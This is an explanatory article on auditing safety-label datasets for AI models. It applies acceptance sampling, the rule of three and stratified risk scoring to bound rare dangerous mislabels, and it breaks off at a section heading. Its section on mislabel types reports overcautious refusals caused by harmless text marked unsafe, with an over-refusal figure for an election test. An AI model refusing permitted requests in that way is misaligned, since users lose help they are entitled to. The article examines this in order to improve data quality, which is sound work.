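# How much auditing is needed to bound rare catastrophic mislabels in safety datasets

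## Safety labels, dangerous mislabels and why they are checked by sample

Companies that build AI language models train them to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with a weapon. They also run separate filters that block dangerous conversations, and some companies remove dangerous text from their training data. All of this depends on safety labels, which are verdicts, usually "safe" or "unsafe", that a person or another AI model has attached to a question, an answer or a document. The training software doesn't check the labels, and nobody rereads an example to see whether its label is right unless the company arranges it.

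Companies buy much of this labelling from contractors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses outside platforms to find workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas. Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

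The labelled data arrives in batches called lots, a term from factory inspection for a batch that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. An audit relabels some or all of a lot more carefully to find wrong labels. The most important errors are dangerous mislabels, which are dangerous examples labelled "safe" or dangerous answers that an annotator marked as the better of two. The buyer wants to know how large an audit must be for a clean result to mean that the lot contains few dangerous mislabels.

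### What a label decides

Labels are used most directly in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an already capable model on example conversations. Fine-tuning makes each word of the example answer more probable after the words before it, so the model learns to imitate whatever answer it is given. To teach refusal, developers mix ordinary questions and answers with dangerous questions followed by refusals. The label on a question determines whether a refusal or a full answer follows it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up only about 5 per cent of the data but were often enough to get safe responses to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

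To make a preference pair, an annotator compares two answers to the same question, and training then pushes the model towards the preferred one. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection that developers have used for more than 200 models, consists of such pairs. For its harmlessness part, crowdworkers were told only to pick the more harmful of two answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2024) points out that when both answers are bad, the "harmless" one is merely less bad. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another public collection, the preferred answer can also be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example from it in which a user wants to hide a licence plate and drive off with free petrol. According to the paper, the preferred answer assists and the rejected one does not.

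A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a question or an answer and returns a verdict, so that the developer can block what it flags. Anthropic (2026) runs such automated filters against attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. The training sets are large. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with more than 1.19 million examples, many of them labelled by a vote among several AI models. The balance of safe and unsafe examples also affects the verdicts. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier passed some borderline cases that it had blocked before.

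Labels can also affect a model indirectly, by determining which documents are removed before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to help keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. In one version of their filter, the classifier was applied only to documents that a keyword list had flagged. If a harmful document in the classifier's training set is labelled safe, the classifier's decision boundary shifts, and similar documents stay in the model's training data.

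### One label, from contractor to training run

Suppose a developer orders a million labelled question-and-answer pairs. In one pair, the question asks how to make a poisonous gas from household products, supposedly for a safety lesson, and the answer gives products and amounts. An annotator several hours into a shift reads "safety lesson", mistakes the exchange for a warning and marks it safe. A reviewer agrees. In a project described by 凤凰网, finished work also goes to a reviewer, and managers told workers neither whose AI they were training nor what the project was for. The developer's auditors then check a random sample of 1,000 pairs, which has a one in a thousand chance of including this one, and accept the whole dataset.

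The effect of the wrong label depends on how the data is used. In fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce the recipe. In a preference set that pairs the recipe with a refusal, training rewards the recipe over the refusal. A guard model gets one training example in which a recipe with a classroom excuse is labeled safe, and an attacker who tries that excuse may get through. A filter for training documents becomes more likely to keep pages written in the same way.

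One such label may well have no measurable effect, and only experiments can show how many it would take to have one. But the correct labels around it protect less than their number suggests. Hundreds of thousands of correct labels on cookery, homework and insults provide little information about poisonous gas, and the lot may contain only a few dozen examples similar to this one.

### Dangerous marked safe, harmless marked dangerous

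Safety labels can mark harmless text as unsafe or harmful text as safe. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives real examples of both. In one, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it, and the label is "unsafe". In another, an assistant explains how to drug someone at a bar, and the label is "harmless". *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found both kinds of error when annotators rechecked WildGuardMix, another public dataset.

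A harmless example marked dangerous makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The words "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound alarming, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) notes that they are everyday terms for anyone who works with SQL databases. Refusing requests because they contain such words annoys users, and at the extreme it also reduces safety. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, note from their work at Cisco that customers switch off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations. Still, each unnecessary refusal does little harm, the many people affected notice and complain, and a developer can measure the problem. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 legitimate and 300 harmful requests about elections. The model refused 0.33 per cent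 of the legitimate requests and responded safely to every harmful one.

A dangerous example mislabeled as safe leads to far fewer complaints, because users have little reason to complain when a model answers a question it should have refused. The developer may learn of the weakness only after it has caused harm, which may be large and irreversible.

Data filtering gives some idea of how developers weigh the two errors. *DETER* (2026), which uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, notes that a document the filter misses remains available for ordinary training, while a document removed by mistake takes useful text with it. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much. Their stronger filter, a simple keyword list, removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. In that setting, removing harmless documents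 did almost no damage. The same choice would be much worse for a classifier that sits between a company and its customers.

A single accuracy figure hides all this because it weights both errors equally. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) argues more generally that an annotation error's impact depends on its severity and consequences as well as on whether it occurs.

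### Errors and disagreements

Some labels that an auditor would change are not mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. The rest is legitimate variation between people, which is common. The paper cites an analysis of two preference collections in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

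*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) groups labeling problems by remedy, which is more useful to a buyer. Some annotators judge the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the answer; they need better training, and the buyer needs quality control. A rule against "offensive language" that doesn't say whether a lesson may quote it needs rewriting. When annotators disagree about what harm is, more checking won't make them agree, so the developer has to decide how to accommodate their views.

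People disagree far more on some topics than on others. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators the same detailed rulebooks they gave AI models. Three annotators disagreed about the user's intent in 2.3% of conversations when the category was hate speech and 30.1% when it was non-violent crime. Some developers now have a separate label for disagreement. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses three AI judges and five levels, and reserves the highest and lowest levels for unanimous verdicts.

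It makes sense to count as dangerous mislabels only cases that the buyer's written policy settles. If an auditor counts every difference of opinion as an error, a large lot will produce thousands of errors, and the few serious ones, such as a poison recipe labeled safe, will be hard to find among them. Preference pairs are difficult to fit to this rule. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers has followed the instructions, but the training data then contains a dangerous answer marked as preferred. That pair has to count as a dangerous mislabel because the model is trained on the label, without the annotator's reasons.

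### Why the buyer checks a sample

Checking every label would be the simplest remedy, but it is slow and expensive. If a careful expert needs two minutes per label, a million labels take about 33,000 hours, or roughly seventeen years of full-time work for one person. Even cheap labels are expensive in bulk. Jigsaw, a Google unit, paid 1.5 cents per judgement in a dataset of about two million comments, and Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of ten annotations per comment at roughly two million dollars.

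Buyers therefore inspect only a sample of the labels. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) borrows a procedure the US military used to judge equipment on delivery. Inspectors check a sample from each batch and reject the whole batch if the sample has too many defects. Research practice is looser. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of published datasets, found that 64 of 80 reported error rates came from a subset of the data, with a median size of 200 examples. No publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

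In a random sample, every label in the lot has the same chance of selection. Auditors who pick out suspicious-looking labels may find more errors per hour, but they learn little about the labels they don't check, so Klie and colleagues prefer random sampling for measuring quality. A random sample lets the buyer calculate the probability of detection, which is the chance that the audit finds at least one dangerous mislabel if the lot holds a given number. The buyer can also calculate an upper bound on the number of dangerous mislabels in the lot. If the sample is clean, meaning it contains no dangerous mislabels, the 95 per cent upper bound is the number at which a clean sample would occur only one time in twenty. If the lot held more than that, a clean sample would be even less likely.

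A lot of 1,000,000 labels that contains 100 dangerous mislabels is 99.99 per cent accurate on this kind of error. Auditors who draw 1,000 of those labels at random and judge every one correctly will still find no dangerous mislabels about nine times in ten, because a sample of that size contains only 0.1 of them on average. The table gives the chance of finding none for other numbers of mislabels in a lot of this size.

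| Dangerous mislabels in the lot | Share of the lot | Chance that 1,000 random checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

The bottom row is the upper bound. A buyer who finds nothing in 1,000 checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the lot holds at most about 3,000 dangerous mislabels, thirty times the true number in the example. The same audit works well for ordinary errors. If 3 per cent of all labels are wrong, the auditors will find about 30 errors and can estimate the rate to within roughly one percentage point.

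A bigger sample does not help if the contract measures only overall accuracy. Second Talent's *Data Annotation SLAs*, a vendor's guide, offers sample terms that require overall accuracy of at least 97 per cent on a random tenth of the work. For the invented lot, that means 100,000 checks, which would find about ten of the hundred dangerous mislabels. The lot could still easily pass, because ten errors in 100,000 lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The guide sensibly sets a separate limit for critical errors.

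How many labels the buyer should check depends on how many dangerous mislabels are tolerable, how reliably auditors detect them, and where in the lot they are. The buyer sets the tolerance, either as the number of dangerous mislabels at which the lot should fail (the tolerance count) or as a share of the lot (the tolerance rate). If 3,000 dangerous mislabels in a million would not damage a model, 1,000 checks that find none would be enough. If 100 would damage it, the same result would be very weak evidence that the lot is safe.

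The example also assumed perfect auditors. Auditor sensitivity is the probability that an auditor who looks at a dangerous mislabel recognises it. If it is one half, the chance that the audit finds nothing in the lot with 100 dangerous mislabels rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and the buyer has to double the sample to bring it back to 90. Auditors who work from the same instructions as the annotators may be fooled by the same classroom excuse.

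A simple random sample of labels is equally likely to catch the 100 mislabels whether they are scattered across the lot or concentrated in one part of it. A buyer who knew which part could do far better by checking only there. If all 100 were among 10,000 chemistry questions, for example, the same 1,000 checks on those questions alone would almost certainly find several. But if the buyer checked only chemistry and the mislabels were among the biology questions, the checks would find none, and the result would not reveal the mistake.

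## How many labels must be checked if the sample is random

A buyer who doesn't know where in a lot the dangerous mislabels are has to draw labels at random. The number of checks then depends on how many dangerous mislabels would make the lot unacceptable and how large a chance of passing such a lot the buyer will accept. Telephone engineers worked out the arithmetic in the 1920s to inspect factory parts. They assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect, and the calculations here assume the same, although real auditors miss some mislabels.

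### Acceptance sampling

Dodge and Romig, working at the Bell telephone company, asked in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) how little inspection a factory could do and still keep bad lots from its customers. Their inspector draws a random sample of n pieces from a lot of N and counts the defects. The lot passes if the count is at most c, a limit set beforehand and called the acceptance number. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece. Engineers call this acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, its purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable. Estimating the lot's quality is a different task and usually takes more checks.

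Because the sample is random, a bad lot sometimes passes and a good one sometimes fails. A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability that a lot passes at each defect rate. It starts at 100 per cent for a lot without defects and falls as the rate rises. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a plan that checks 134 pieces from a lot of 1,000 and allows up to three defects. Under this plan, a lot passes about 97 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of its pieces are defective, and about 8 per cent of the time if 5 per cent are.

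Two points on the curve are usually enough to describe a plan. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a defect rate that the buyer is routinely willing to accept, and the producer's risk is the chance that a lot at the AQL fails. The lot tolerance is a much higher rate, at which the buyer wants lots to fail, and the consumer's risk, β, is the chance that a lot at this rate passes. For safety labels, the lot tolerance is the tolerance rate, p. Industry commonly sets the producer's risk at 5 per cent and the consumer's risk at 10 per cent. Dangerous mislabels justify a stricter consumer's risk, so the calculations below use 5 per cent unless otherwise stated.

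### Why an acceptable quality level is the wrong starting point

Many published tables, including the US Military Standard 105E, let an inspector look up a plan by lot size and AQL. They work best for a buyer who continually receives lots from the same seller. They are poorly suited to rare and serious errors, because an AQL determines which lots will nearly always pass but not which lots will fail.

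Suppose a buyer sets a very strict AQL of 0.01 per cent for dangerous mislabels, which is 100 in a lot of a million, and wants such lots to pass 95 per cent of the time. The buyer can achieve this by checking 512 labels and accepting the lot only if none of them is a dangerous mislabel. But under this plan, a lot with 1,000 dangerous mislabels still passes 60 per cent of the time. The chance of passing falls to 5 per cent only when the lot contains about 5,800, or 58 times the AQL. A lower AQL requires a larger sample, but the factor of 58 stays the same for any plan of this kind with these two chances of passing. A contract that specifies an AQL of 0.01 per cent therefore gives the buyer much less protection than it appears to.

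The buyer should begin with the lot tolerance, as Dodge and Romig did. The ready-made tables in their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) cover lot tolerances from 0.5 to 10 per cent, which don't go low enough, because 0.5 per cent of a million labels is 5,000 dangerous mislabels. Dodge and Romig also warned that sampling may not be suitable for a vitally important characteristic if the factory can feasibly inspect every piece.

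### Zero-defect plans and the rule of three

The smallest sample for a given tolerance rate comes from a zero-defect plan, in which a single dangerous mislabel in the sample is enough to fail the lot. If a share p of the labels are dangerous mislabels, one random check misses them with probability 1 − p. As long as the lot is much larger than the sample, n checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants this probability to equal the consumer's risk:

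(1 − p)^n = β, and therefore n = ln β / ln(1 − p)

For a β of 5 per cent, ln β is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, explain it intuitively by saying that the sample should be large enough that the auditor would expect to see three bad items in it. Such a sample will contain at least one bad item about 95 per cent of the time.

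| Tolerance rate | Dangerous mislabels per million | Checks needed, all clean | Expert time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

Making the tolerance p ten times stricter requires ten times as many checks. Cutting the consumer's risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent requires only roughly 50 per cent more, for a total of about 4.6/p. Someone who can't make enough checks for the tolerance they want therefore gains little by settling for lower confidence.

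The same rule gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of dangerous mislabels when a random sample of n labels contains none. The median audit in the published datasets surveyed earlier had 200 examples. Even if none of those 200 had been dangerously mislabelled, up to 1.5 per cent of the dataset's labels could have been, which is 15,000 in a dataset of a million.

The same limits apply to tests of finished models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, a test must require at least 299 harmless answers in a row to keep the model's chance of passing below 5 per cent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that test but far too small for a harm that appears once in 10,000 answers.

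The formula does not include the size of the lot, which many people find hard to believe. Aslam and colleagues illustrate this with well-mixed white sand containing a fixed fraction of black grains. A handful is enough to find a black grain, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

### When the limit is a count

The sand comparison applies only if the buyer cares about the fraction of labels that are wrong. Suppose 100 poison recipes labelled "safe" are enough to damage a model, however much harmless text surrounds them. Then the limit is a tolerance count, D, and the number of labels to check depends heavily on the size of the lot. Only training experiments can show which kind of limit is right, but a buyer should know the arithmetic of both because the choice greatly affects the cost of an audit.

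To derive the sample size, we can treat the auditors' n checked labels as fixed and place the D mislabels at random, one after another, in different positions in the lot of N labels. The first mislabel escapes if it falls on an unchecked label, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it escapes, there is one fewer unchecked position and one fewer position overall, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower. The chance that all D escape is therefore slightly below (1 − n/N)^D. Dodge and Romig's equations give this same expression for an acceptance number of zero. Setting it equal to β, the risk the buyer accepts of missing every mislabel, gives a sample size of N(1 − β^(1/D)).

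That is slightly more than necessary, because the later mislabels have smaller chances of escaping than the first. Aslam and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with the average of the numbers N, N − 1 and so on down to N − D + 1, which are the denominators in the chain of probabilities:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

They proved that the formula never gives too small a sample, and that the sample is at most three items too large for any confidence level up to 99.75 per cent. The formula was meant for election officials with pocket calculators. An earlier version, in Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006), is even simpler: N(1 − e^(−3/D)) for 95 per cent confidence.

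For a lot of one million labels, the formula gives these numbers.

| Tolerance count | Checks needed, all clean | Sampling fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 258,900 | 26% |
| 100 | 29,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2,990 | 0.3% |

If even one dangerous mislabel is too many, random sampling saves almost no work, because the buyer has to check 95 per cent of the lot to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and all of the lot to be certain. At two minutes a label, a limit of ten still takes more than four years of one expert's working time, while a limit of 1,000 takes about two and a half weeks. A buyer should therefore establish whether the limit is nearer to ten or to 1,000 before debating audit methods.

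The next table shows how the two kinds of limit scale with lot size. In one column the tolerance rate is fixed at 0.1 per cent, and in the other the tolerance count is fixed at ten. The two limits are the same for a lot of 10,000 labels.

| Lot size | Checks for a rate of 0.1% | Checks for a count of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,588 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 2,950 | 25,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 258,900 |
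| 10,000,000 | 2,994 | 2,589,000 |

The sample hardly has to grow with the lot when the tolerance is a rate, because a larger lot at that rate contains more mislabels for the auditors to find. When the tolerance is a fixed count, such as ten mislabels, the sample has to grow in proportion to the lot, because the additional labels dilute the same ten mislabels. If a developer doubles the size of a training set and keeps the same audit, the bound on the rate of dangerous examples stays the same, but the bound on their number doubles.

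When a contract sets the audit at a fixed percentage of the lot, a clean audit gives roughly the same upper bound on the number of dangerous mislabels whatever the lot's size. If the buyer audits a tenth of a lot and finds no dangerous mislabels, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 29. After a clean audit of 1 per cent, it is about 300. For this reason, Aslam and colleagues criticise laws that require a recount of 1 per cent of precincts. By the rule of three, such a recount suffices only if it would take 300 or more corrupted precincts to change the outcome.

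Election auditors can calculate their tolerance count, the smallest number of corrupted precincts that could have changed the winner. Suppose the margin is 1 per cent in a county with 400 equal precincts, and a cheat would not risk changing more than a fifth of the votes in any one precinct. At least ten precincts must then be corrupt to change the winner, and officials need to recount 103, about a quarter of the county. The rule of three gives 120 because it does not account for each precinct being recounted only once. Safety labels have nothing comparable to a margin of victory, so the tolerance count has to come from experiments on models or from a guess.

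The number of checks also depends on how the buyer divides the dataset into lots. Suppose a million labels arrive as 100 lots of 10,000, and the tolerance rate is 0.1 per cent. If the buyer applies the plan to each lot separately, each needs 2,588 checks and the whole dataset needs 258,800. If the buyer treats the dataset as a single lot, it needs 2,990. Checking each lot separately does give a tighter bound on the whole dataset. If all 100 samples are clean, the buyer has checked more than a quarter of the labels without finding a dangerous mislabel, and can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the full million contain fewer than about ten. A buyer who wants only to bound the overall rate at 0.1 per cent can avoid nearly all of that work by pooling the lots.

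Pooling can hide a bad batch. Dodge and Romig advise inspectors to avoid grouping batches made under different conditions, since these are likely to differ in quality. If a delivery of 10,000 labels contained 500 dangerous mislabels, its rate would be 5 per cent, but it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the rate of a pooled lot of a million, which could still pass.

### The price of allowing none

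A zero-defect plan needs the fewest checks, but it often rejects good lots. At a tolerance rate of 0.1 per cent, the buyer checks 2,995 labels. If only 0.01 per cent of the labels in a lot are dangerous mislabels, a tenth of the limit, the sample still contains at least one of them about 26 per cent of the time, and the lot fails.

The buyer can reduce these failures by taking a larger sample and allowing one or two dangerous mislabels. To keep the consumer's risk at 5 per cent, the sample must contain about 4.7/p labels if the buyer allows one dangerous mislabel and about 6.3/p if the buyer allows two. The multipliers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare items in a large sample. The chance of seeing one or none is 5 per cent when the average is 4.74, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 5 per cent when the average is 6.30.

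Whether the extra checks reduce the total number of checks depends on what happens to a rejected lot. In Dodge and Romig's procedure, an inspector checks every remaining piece in it. The 1941 paper gives an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3 per cent, a consumer's risk of 10 per cent and a usual defect rate of 0.45 per cent. The zero-defect plan checks 75 pieces, but 29 per cent of the lots fail, and inspecting those in full raises the average to 340 pieces a lot. A plan that checks 170 pieces and allows two defects fails 4 per cent of the lots and averages 205 pieces a lot.

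The difference is far greater for large lots. The figures below use the same reasoning for a lot of a million labels, with a tolerance rate of 0.1 per cent and a true contractor rate of 0.01 per cent.

| Dangerous mislabels allowed in the sample | Sample size | Chance that the good lot fails | Average checks if failed lots are fully relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 261,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 8% | 87,000 |
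| 2 | 6,290 | 2.6% | 32,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.1% | 11,300 |

Each of these plans gives the buyer the same 5 per cent consumer's risk. The plan with the smallest sample is by far the most expensive. This holds even if the contractor does the relabelling because, as Dodge and Romig note, the customer probably pays for it anyway.

Some buyers will be reluctant to accept a lot in which the auditors have found five poison recipes marked "safe". They can correct those five and look for other mislabels by the same annotator or on the same subject. The acceptance number only determines whether the whole lot fails. However, the comparison assumes that the buyer knows the contractor's usual rate fairly well, and for dangerous mislabels nobody may have measured it. If the usual rate were 0.05 per cent, half the tolerance, the plan that allows five would fail the lot nearly half the time, and a still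 larger sample would be worth its cost.

### Checking in stages

An inspector who checks in stages can often stop early. In double sampling, the inspector draws a small first sample, accepts the lot if the sample is very good, rejects it if the sample is very bad, and otherwise draws a second sample. The double version of the textbook's 134-check plan uses 88 checks in the first sample and, if needed, 88 more in the second. The consumer's risk is practically the same, 7.8 per cent, and the average number of checks is below 134 at every defect rate. Dodge and Romig report that double sampling generally saved more than 10 per cent of the inspection work and sometimes as much as 50 per cent. The savings were largest with large lots and low defect rates.

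In sequential sampling, the auditor checks one item at a time and decides after each whether to accept the lot, reject it or continue. Dodge and Romig found that single sampling often had the advantage in factories, because going back for more pieces interrupts the work. This is less of a problem for labels, since a buyer can shuffle the lot once and let the auditors work down the list.

Klie and colleagues, who brought this kind of inspection to data annotation, compared the number of checks needed for single, double and sequential plans with the number needed for a confidence interval. They recommend such an interval over the single figure, with no margin of error, that annotation projects usually give when they report an error rate. The comparison used batches of 1,000 examples and two settings. In the strict setting, an error rate of 1 per cent was acceptable and 3 per cent was unacceptable;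 in the relaxed setting, the rates were 2 and 5 per cent. The best sequential plan needed about half as many checks as the confidence interval, which is the basis for their reported saving of up to 50 per cent.

They then simulated audits of two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with marked names, 6.42 per cent of the sentences contained an error. Under the strict setting, a single plan required checking 585 sentences, while sequential sampling required 92 on average and nearly always led to rejection. In a collection of IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 2.01 per cent, between the acceptable and unacceptable levels. The single plan required 682 checks and the best sequential plan required 462, and the results were inconclusive.

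These savings don't apply to catastrophic mislabels. Even the lower of the two unacceptable rates, 3 per cent, would mean 30,000 errors in a lot of a million. Sequential sampling also saved most on the worst dataset, because errors accumulate quickly in a bad batch and the auditor can stop early. In a lot nearly free of dangerous mislabels, the auditor finds almost only clean labels and has to keep checking. If the buyer accepted the lot after fewer than 2,995 clean labels, a lot with a mislabel rate of 0.1 per cent would pass more than 5 per cent of the time, however the sampling was divided into stages.

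Checking in stages can reduce the number of checks needed to tolerate a few errors. If the tolerance is 0.1 per cent and the contractor delivers 0.01 per cent, as before, the single-stage plan that allows two dangerous mislabels needs 6,290 checks. A sequential plan with both risks at 5 per cent averages roughly 4,000, and most good lots pass after about 3,300 clean labels. That saves about a third of the checks while failing few good lots. At a tolerance of 0.001 per cent, each of these counts is a hundred times larger for a very large lot, so even with the saving the audit is too large for most buyers.

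### The chance that an accepted lot is bad

A consumer's risk of 5 per cent means that a bad lot has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, not that 95 per cent of accepted lots are good. Klie and colleagues make a mistake of this kind when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". Taken literally, this would mean that only one accepted batch in ten is good under a plan with a β of 10 per cent, and even fewer under a stricter plan with a lower β.

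Dodge and Romig dealt with this question in 1929. They conceded that customers would prefer a guarantee on the share of delivered lots that are bad. But that share also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which may change without warning. They therefore made a guarantee only about the chance that a bad lot passes inspection, because the inspection controls that chance.

The share of accepted lots that are bad depends on how many lots were bad to begin with, even when the plan and its β stay the same. In a made-up example, a zero-defect plan with a β of 5 per cent is applied to 1,000 lots. Of these, 100 are bad, with dangerous mislabels at exactly the tolerance rate, and the other 900 contain none. The plan passes all 900 good lots and about five of the bad ones, so about 0.6 per cent of the accepted lots are bad. If 900 of the 1,000 lots were bad instead, about 45 of them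 would pass along with the 100 good ones, and about 31 per cent of the accepted lots would be bad. If every lot were bad, every accepted lot would be too.

The buyer needs a prior belief about the supplier to estimate how likely an accepted lot is to be bad. They then multiply the prior odds that a lot is bad by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean sample from a bad lot divided by the probability of a clean sample from a good lot. In the example with 100 bad lots, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the odds that an accepted lot is bad are 1 to 180.

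The ratio is only that small if good lots contain no dangerous mislabels. If they contain them at half the tolerance rate, they will often fail to produce a clean sample too. The ratio then rises to about 0.22, and the chance that an accepted lot is bad rises from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent. Kaur shows that for a model that gives harmful answers either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent of the time, 520 clean answers are weak evidence against the higher rate, multiplying its odds by only 0.77.

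Prior beliefs can greatly reduce the number of checks needed, but they can also replace the audit altogether. Suppose the buyer wants at most a 5 per cent chance that an accepted lot is bad, the tolerance rate is 0.1 per cent, and good lots contain no catastrophic mislabels. A buyer who initially thinks the lot is as likely to be bad as good needs about 2,940 clean checks. One who puts the chance of a bad lot at 10 per cent needs about 750. One who puts it at 5 per cent or less needs no audit, and accepts the lot purely on trust in the contractor.

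A belief is better supported if it comes from earlier audits. If a contractor's last ten lots each gave 3,000 clean checks, the buyer has 30,000 clean checks, enough to put the rate below 0.01 per cent. But this helps with the eleventh lot only if the same kind of people label the same kind of material under the same instructions. Veterinarians face a similar difficulty when they survey a herd to show that it is free of disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists methods that require both the prior probability that the population is free of disease and the probability that disease has been introduced. A buyer of labels should likewise allow for new annotators or a new subcontractor since the last audit.

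ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), bases the sampling plan partly on prior belief about the supplier. An auditor chooses a tolerance rate, a confidence level and one of three levels of trust. The low level is for suppliers with a bad record or none, the middle level for those with a middling record or weak evidence of good performance, and the high level for those with strong evidence of good performance. The standard's tables then give a two-stage plan. The lot passes at the first stage only if the sample contains no defects. A few defects lead to a second sample, and more than a few lead to rejection.

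With a tolerance of 1 per cent and a confidence level of 70 per cent, the first sample is 181 items at low trust, 148 at middle trust and 120 at high trust. High trust therefore cuts the first sample by a third compared with low trust, but it also weakens the check. A lot that is exactly 1 per cent defective gives a clean first sample 16 per cent of the time with 181 items and 30 per cent of the time with 120. The table for that confidence level begins at 1 per cent, so a buyer concerned about one dangerous mislabel in 10,000 would have to extend the method to far lower rates, where evidence that a supplier can be trusted is much harder to collect.

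Dodge and Romig also used the supplier's record, but in a safer way. It influenced their choice of acceptance number, and so the amount of work, while the consumer's risk, β, stayed fixed. If a contractor with a good record delivers a bad lot, the lot is more likely to pass under ISO's high-trust plan than under its low-trust plan. Under Dodge and Romig's method, misplaced trust adds work to the audit but does not make the bad lot more likely to pass. When the error is a poison recipe labelled "safe", that is a strong reason to use the supplier's record to plan the work and to keep β fixed.

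## What stratified and risk-based sampling can and cannot save

Random checking is expensive because auditors spend nearly all their time on labels that nobody had reason to doubt. A buyer can often guess better than chance where the dangerous mislabels are. For instance, an AI model could cheaply reread every example in the lot and give it a risk score, and the auditors could concentrate on the labels with the highest scores. When a buyer divides a lot into parts before an audit, statisticians call the parts strata, and sampling each part separately is stratified sampling.

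Suppose a lot of 1,000,000 labels contains 100 dangerous mislabels, and a risk score flags 20,000 labels that include 90 of the 100. The flagged stratum is 2 per cent of the lot but holds 90 per cent of the dangerous mislabels (the score's capture rate). About 1 in 222 flagged labels is a dangerous mislabel, compared with 1 in 98,000 of the rest.

The risk score helps a lot in finding a dangerous mislabel, less in estimating how many there are, and hardly at all in guaranteeing an upper limit on that number.

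| Goal | Checks with a simple random sample | Checks with the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one, with 95% probability | 29,500 | 650 |
| Estimate the total with a standard error of 30 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Guarantee that a lot with 100 fails 95% of the time, capture rate unknown | 29,500 | 29,500 |

### Finding one mislabel

To find one dangerous mislabel, the auditors can ignore the unflagged stratum. The flagged stratum has 20,000 labels, including 90 mislabels, so the formula for a tolerance count gives about 650 checks. At two minutes each, these checks take 22 hours, while the random sample takes almost 1,000 hours.

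Such an audit suits a buyer who already suspects that a batch of data is bad and wants grounds to send it back, because a poison recipe marked "safe" is a mislabel however the auditors found it. But a clean result may only mean that the score failed to capture most of the mislabels. If it had captured only nine of the 100, the same 650 checks would find no mislabels about 74 per cent of the time.

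The buyer could also have all 20,000 flagged labels checked and corrected, in about 670 hours. That would remove 90 of the 100 dangerous mislabels, or one for every 222 checks. This may be the best use of a risk score for many buyers, but it doesn't show how many dangerous mislabels remain in the other 980,000 labels.

### Estimating the total

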